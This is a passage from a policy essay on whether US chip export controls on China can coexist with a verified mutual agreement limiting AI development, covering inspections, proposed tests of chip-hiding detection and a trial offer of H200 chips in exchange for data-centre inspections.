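Chip denial and serious mutual limits can work together if Washington says in advance what China must do to earn relief, and if inspectors can check that China has done it. The agreement must also cover future chip production in both countries, because otherwise each side will worry about how strong the other will become. Inspectors need access to Chinese factories as well as to data centres. Beijing must also get something it can present at home as more than second place, such as an equal cap on training runs or an early date for revising the ratio. China could then help the US continue denying chips to countries that stay out of the agreement, as Scher and colleagues propose.

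Chip denial and mutual limits are incompatible if denial is meant to widen the US lead without limit, because China would then have nothing to gain by signing and the United States could not accept a ceiling on itself. They are also likely to conflict if denial moves most of China's AI work onto chips that nobody outside China can count, or if the two governments hold very different views of how much denial has hurt China.

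Unconditional chip denial still leaves room for agreements that require little of either government, such as the incident channel and the promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions. The Center for American Progress argues that slowing AI development together requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. Self-interest does explain why governments sign, but they would also need inspections to keep complying.

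Current American policy doesn't meet these conditions. Rhodium Group describes it as undecided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls. So far, the US has traded chips for minerals and money, using up possible concessions without gaining anything for safety. Strict enforcement offers China no way to earn relief, and the AI Overwatch Act would make conditional relief even harder.

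### What would test this

The United States could test the inspection methods without China. One team of officials would hide a group of 5,000 AI chips somewhere in the country, and another would try to find it using the records and access a treaty might provide. If the second team usually failed, or took longer than a cheater would need to reach the frontier, a cap on training would be unsafe at any ratio. In a similar test inside one data centre, one team would disguise a training run as ordinary work, to show how much unexplained chip time inspectors could tolerate.

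Huawei's output in 2027 will give some evidence about the expected shift in power. Epoch AI expects a memory shortage to limit that output. If production rises much faster than Epoch AI expects after the November rule on rented compute, denial is probably bringing forward the time when China could reopen an agreement. If it doesn't, the United States has more time to negotiate than critics of the controls think.

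Washington can find out whether China would let inspectors in in exchange for chips only by making an offer. It could propose a trial at one data centre in each country, with the same inspections at both and a fixed number of H200s for the Chinese site after each successful visit. Washington already allows H200 sales under licence, so it would be giving up very little. A second version of the offer could include a date for revising the terms. If Beijing rejected the first version but accepted the second, its objection would be to staying behind permanently. If it rejected both, it would more likely be objecting to the inspectors. Neither government has said it will propose anything like this when Trump and Xi meet in Miami.
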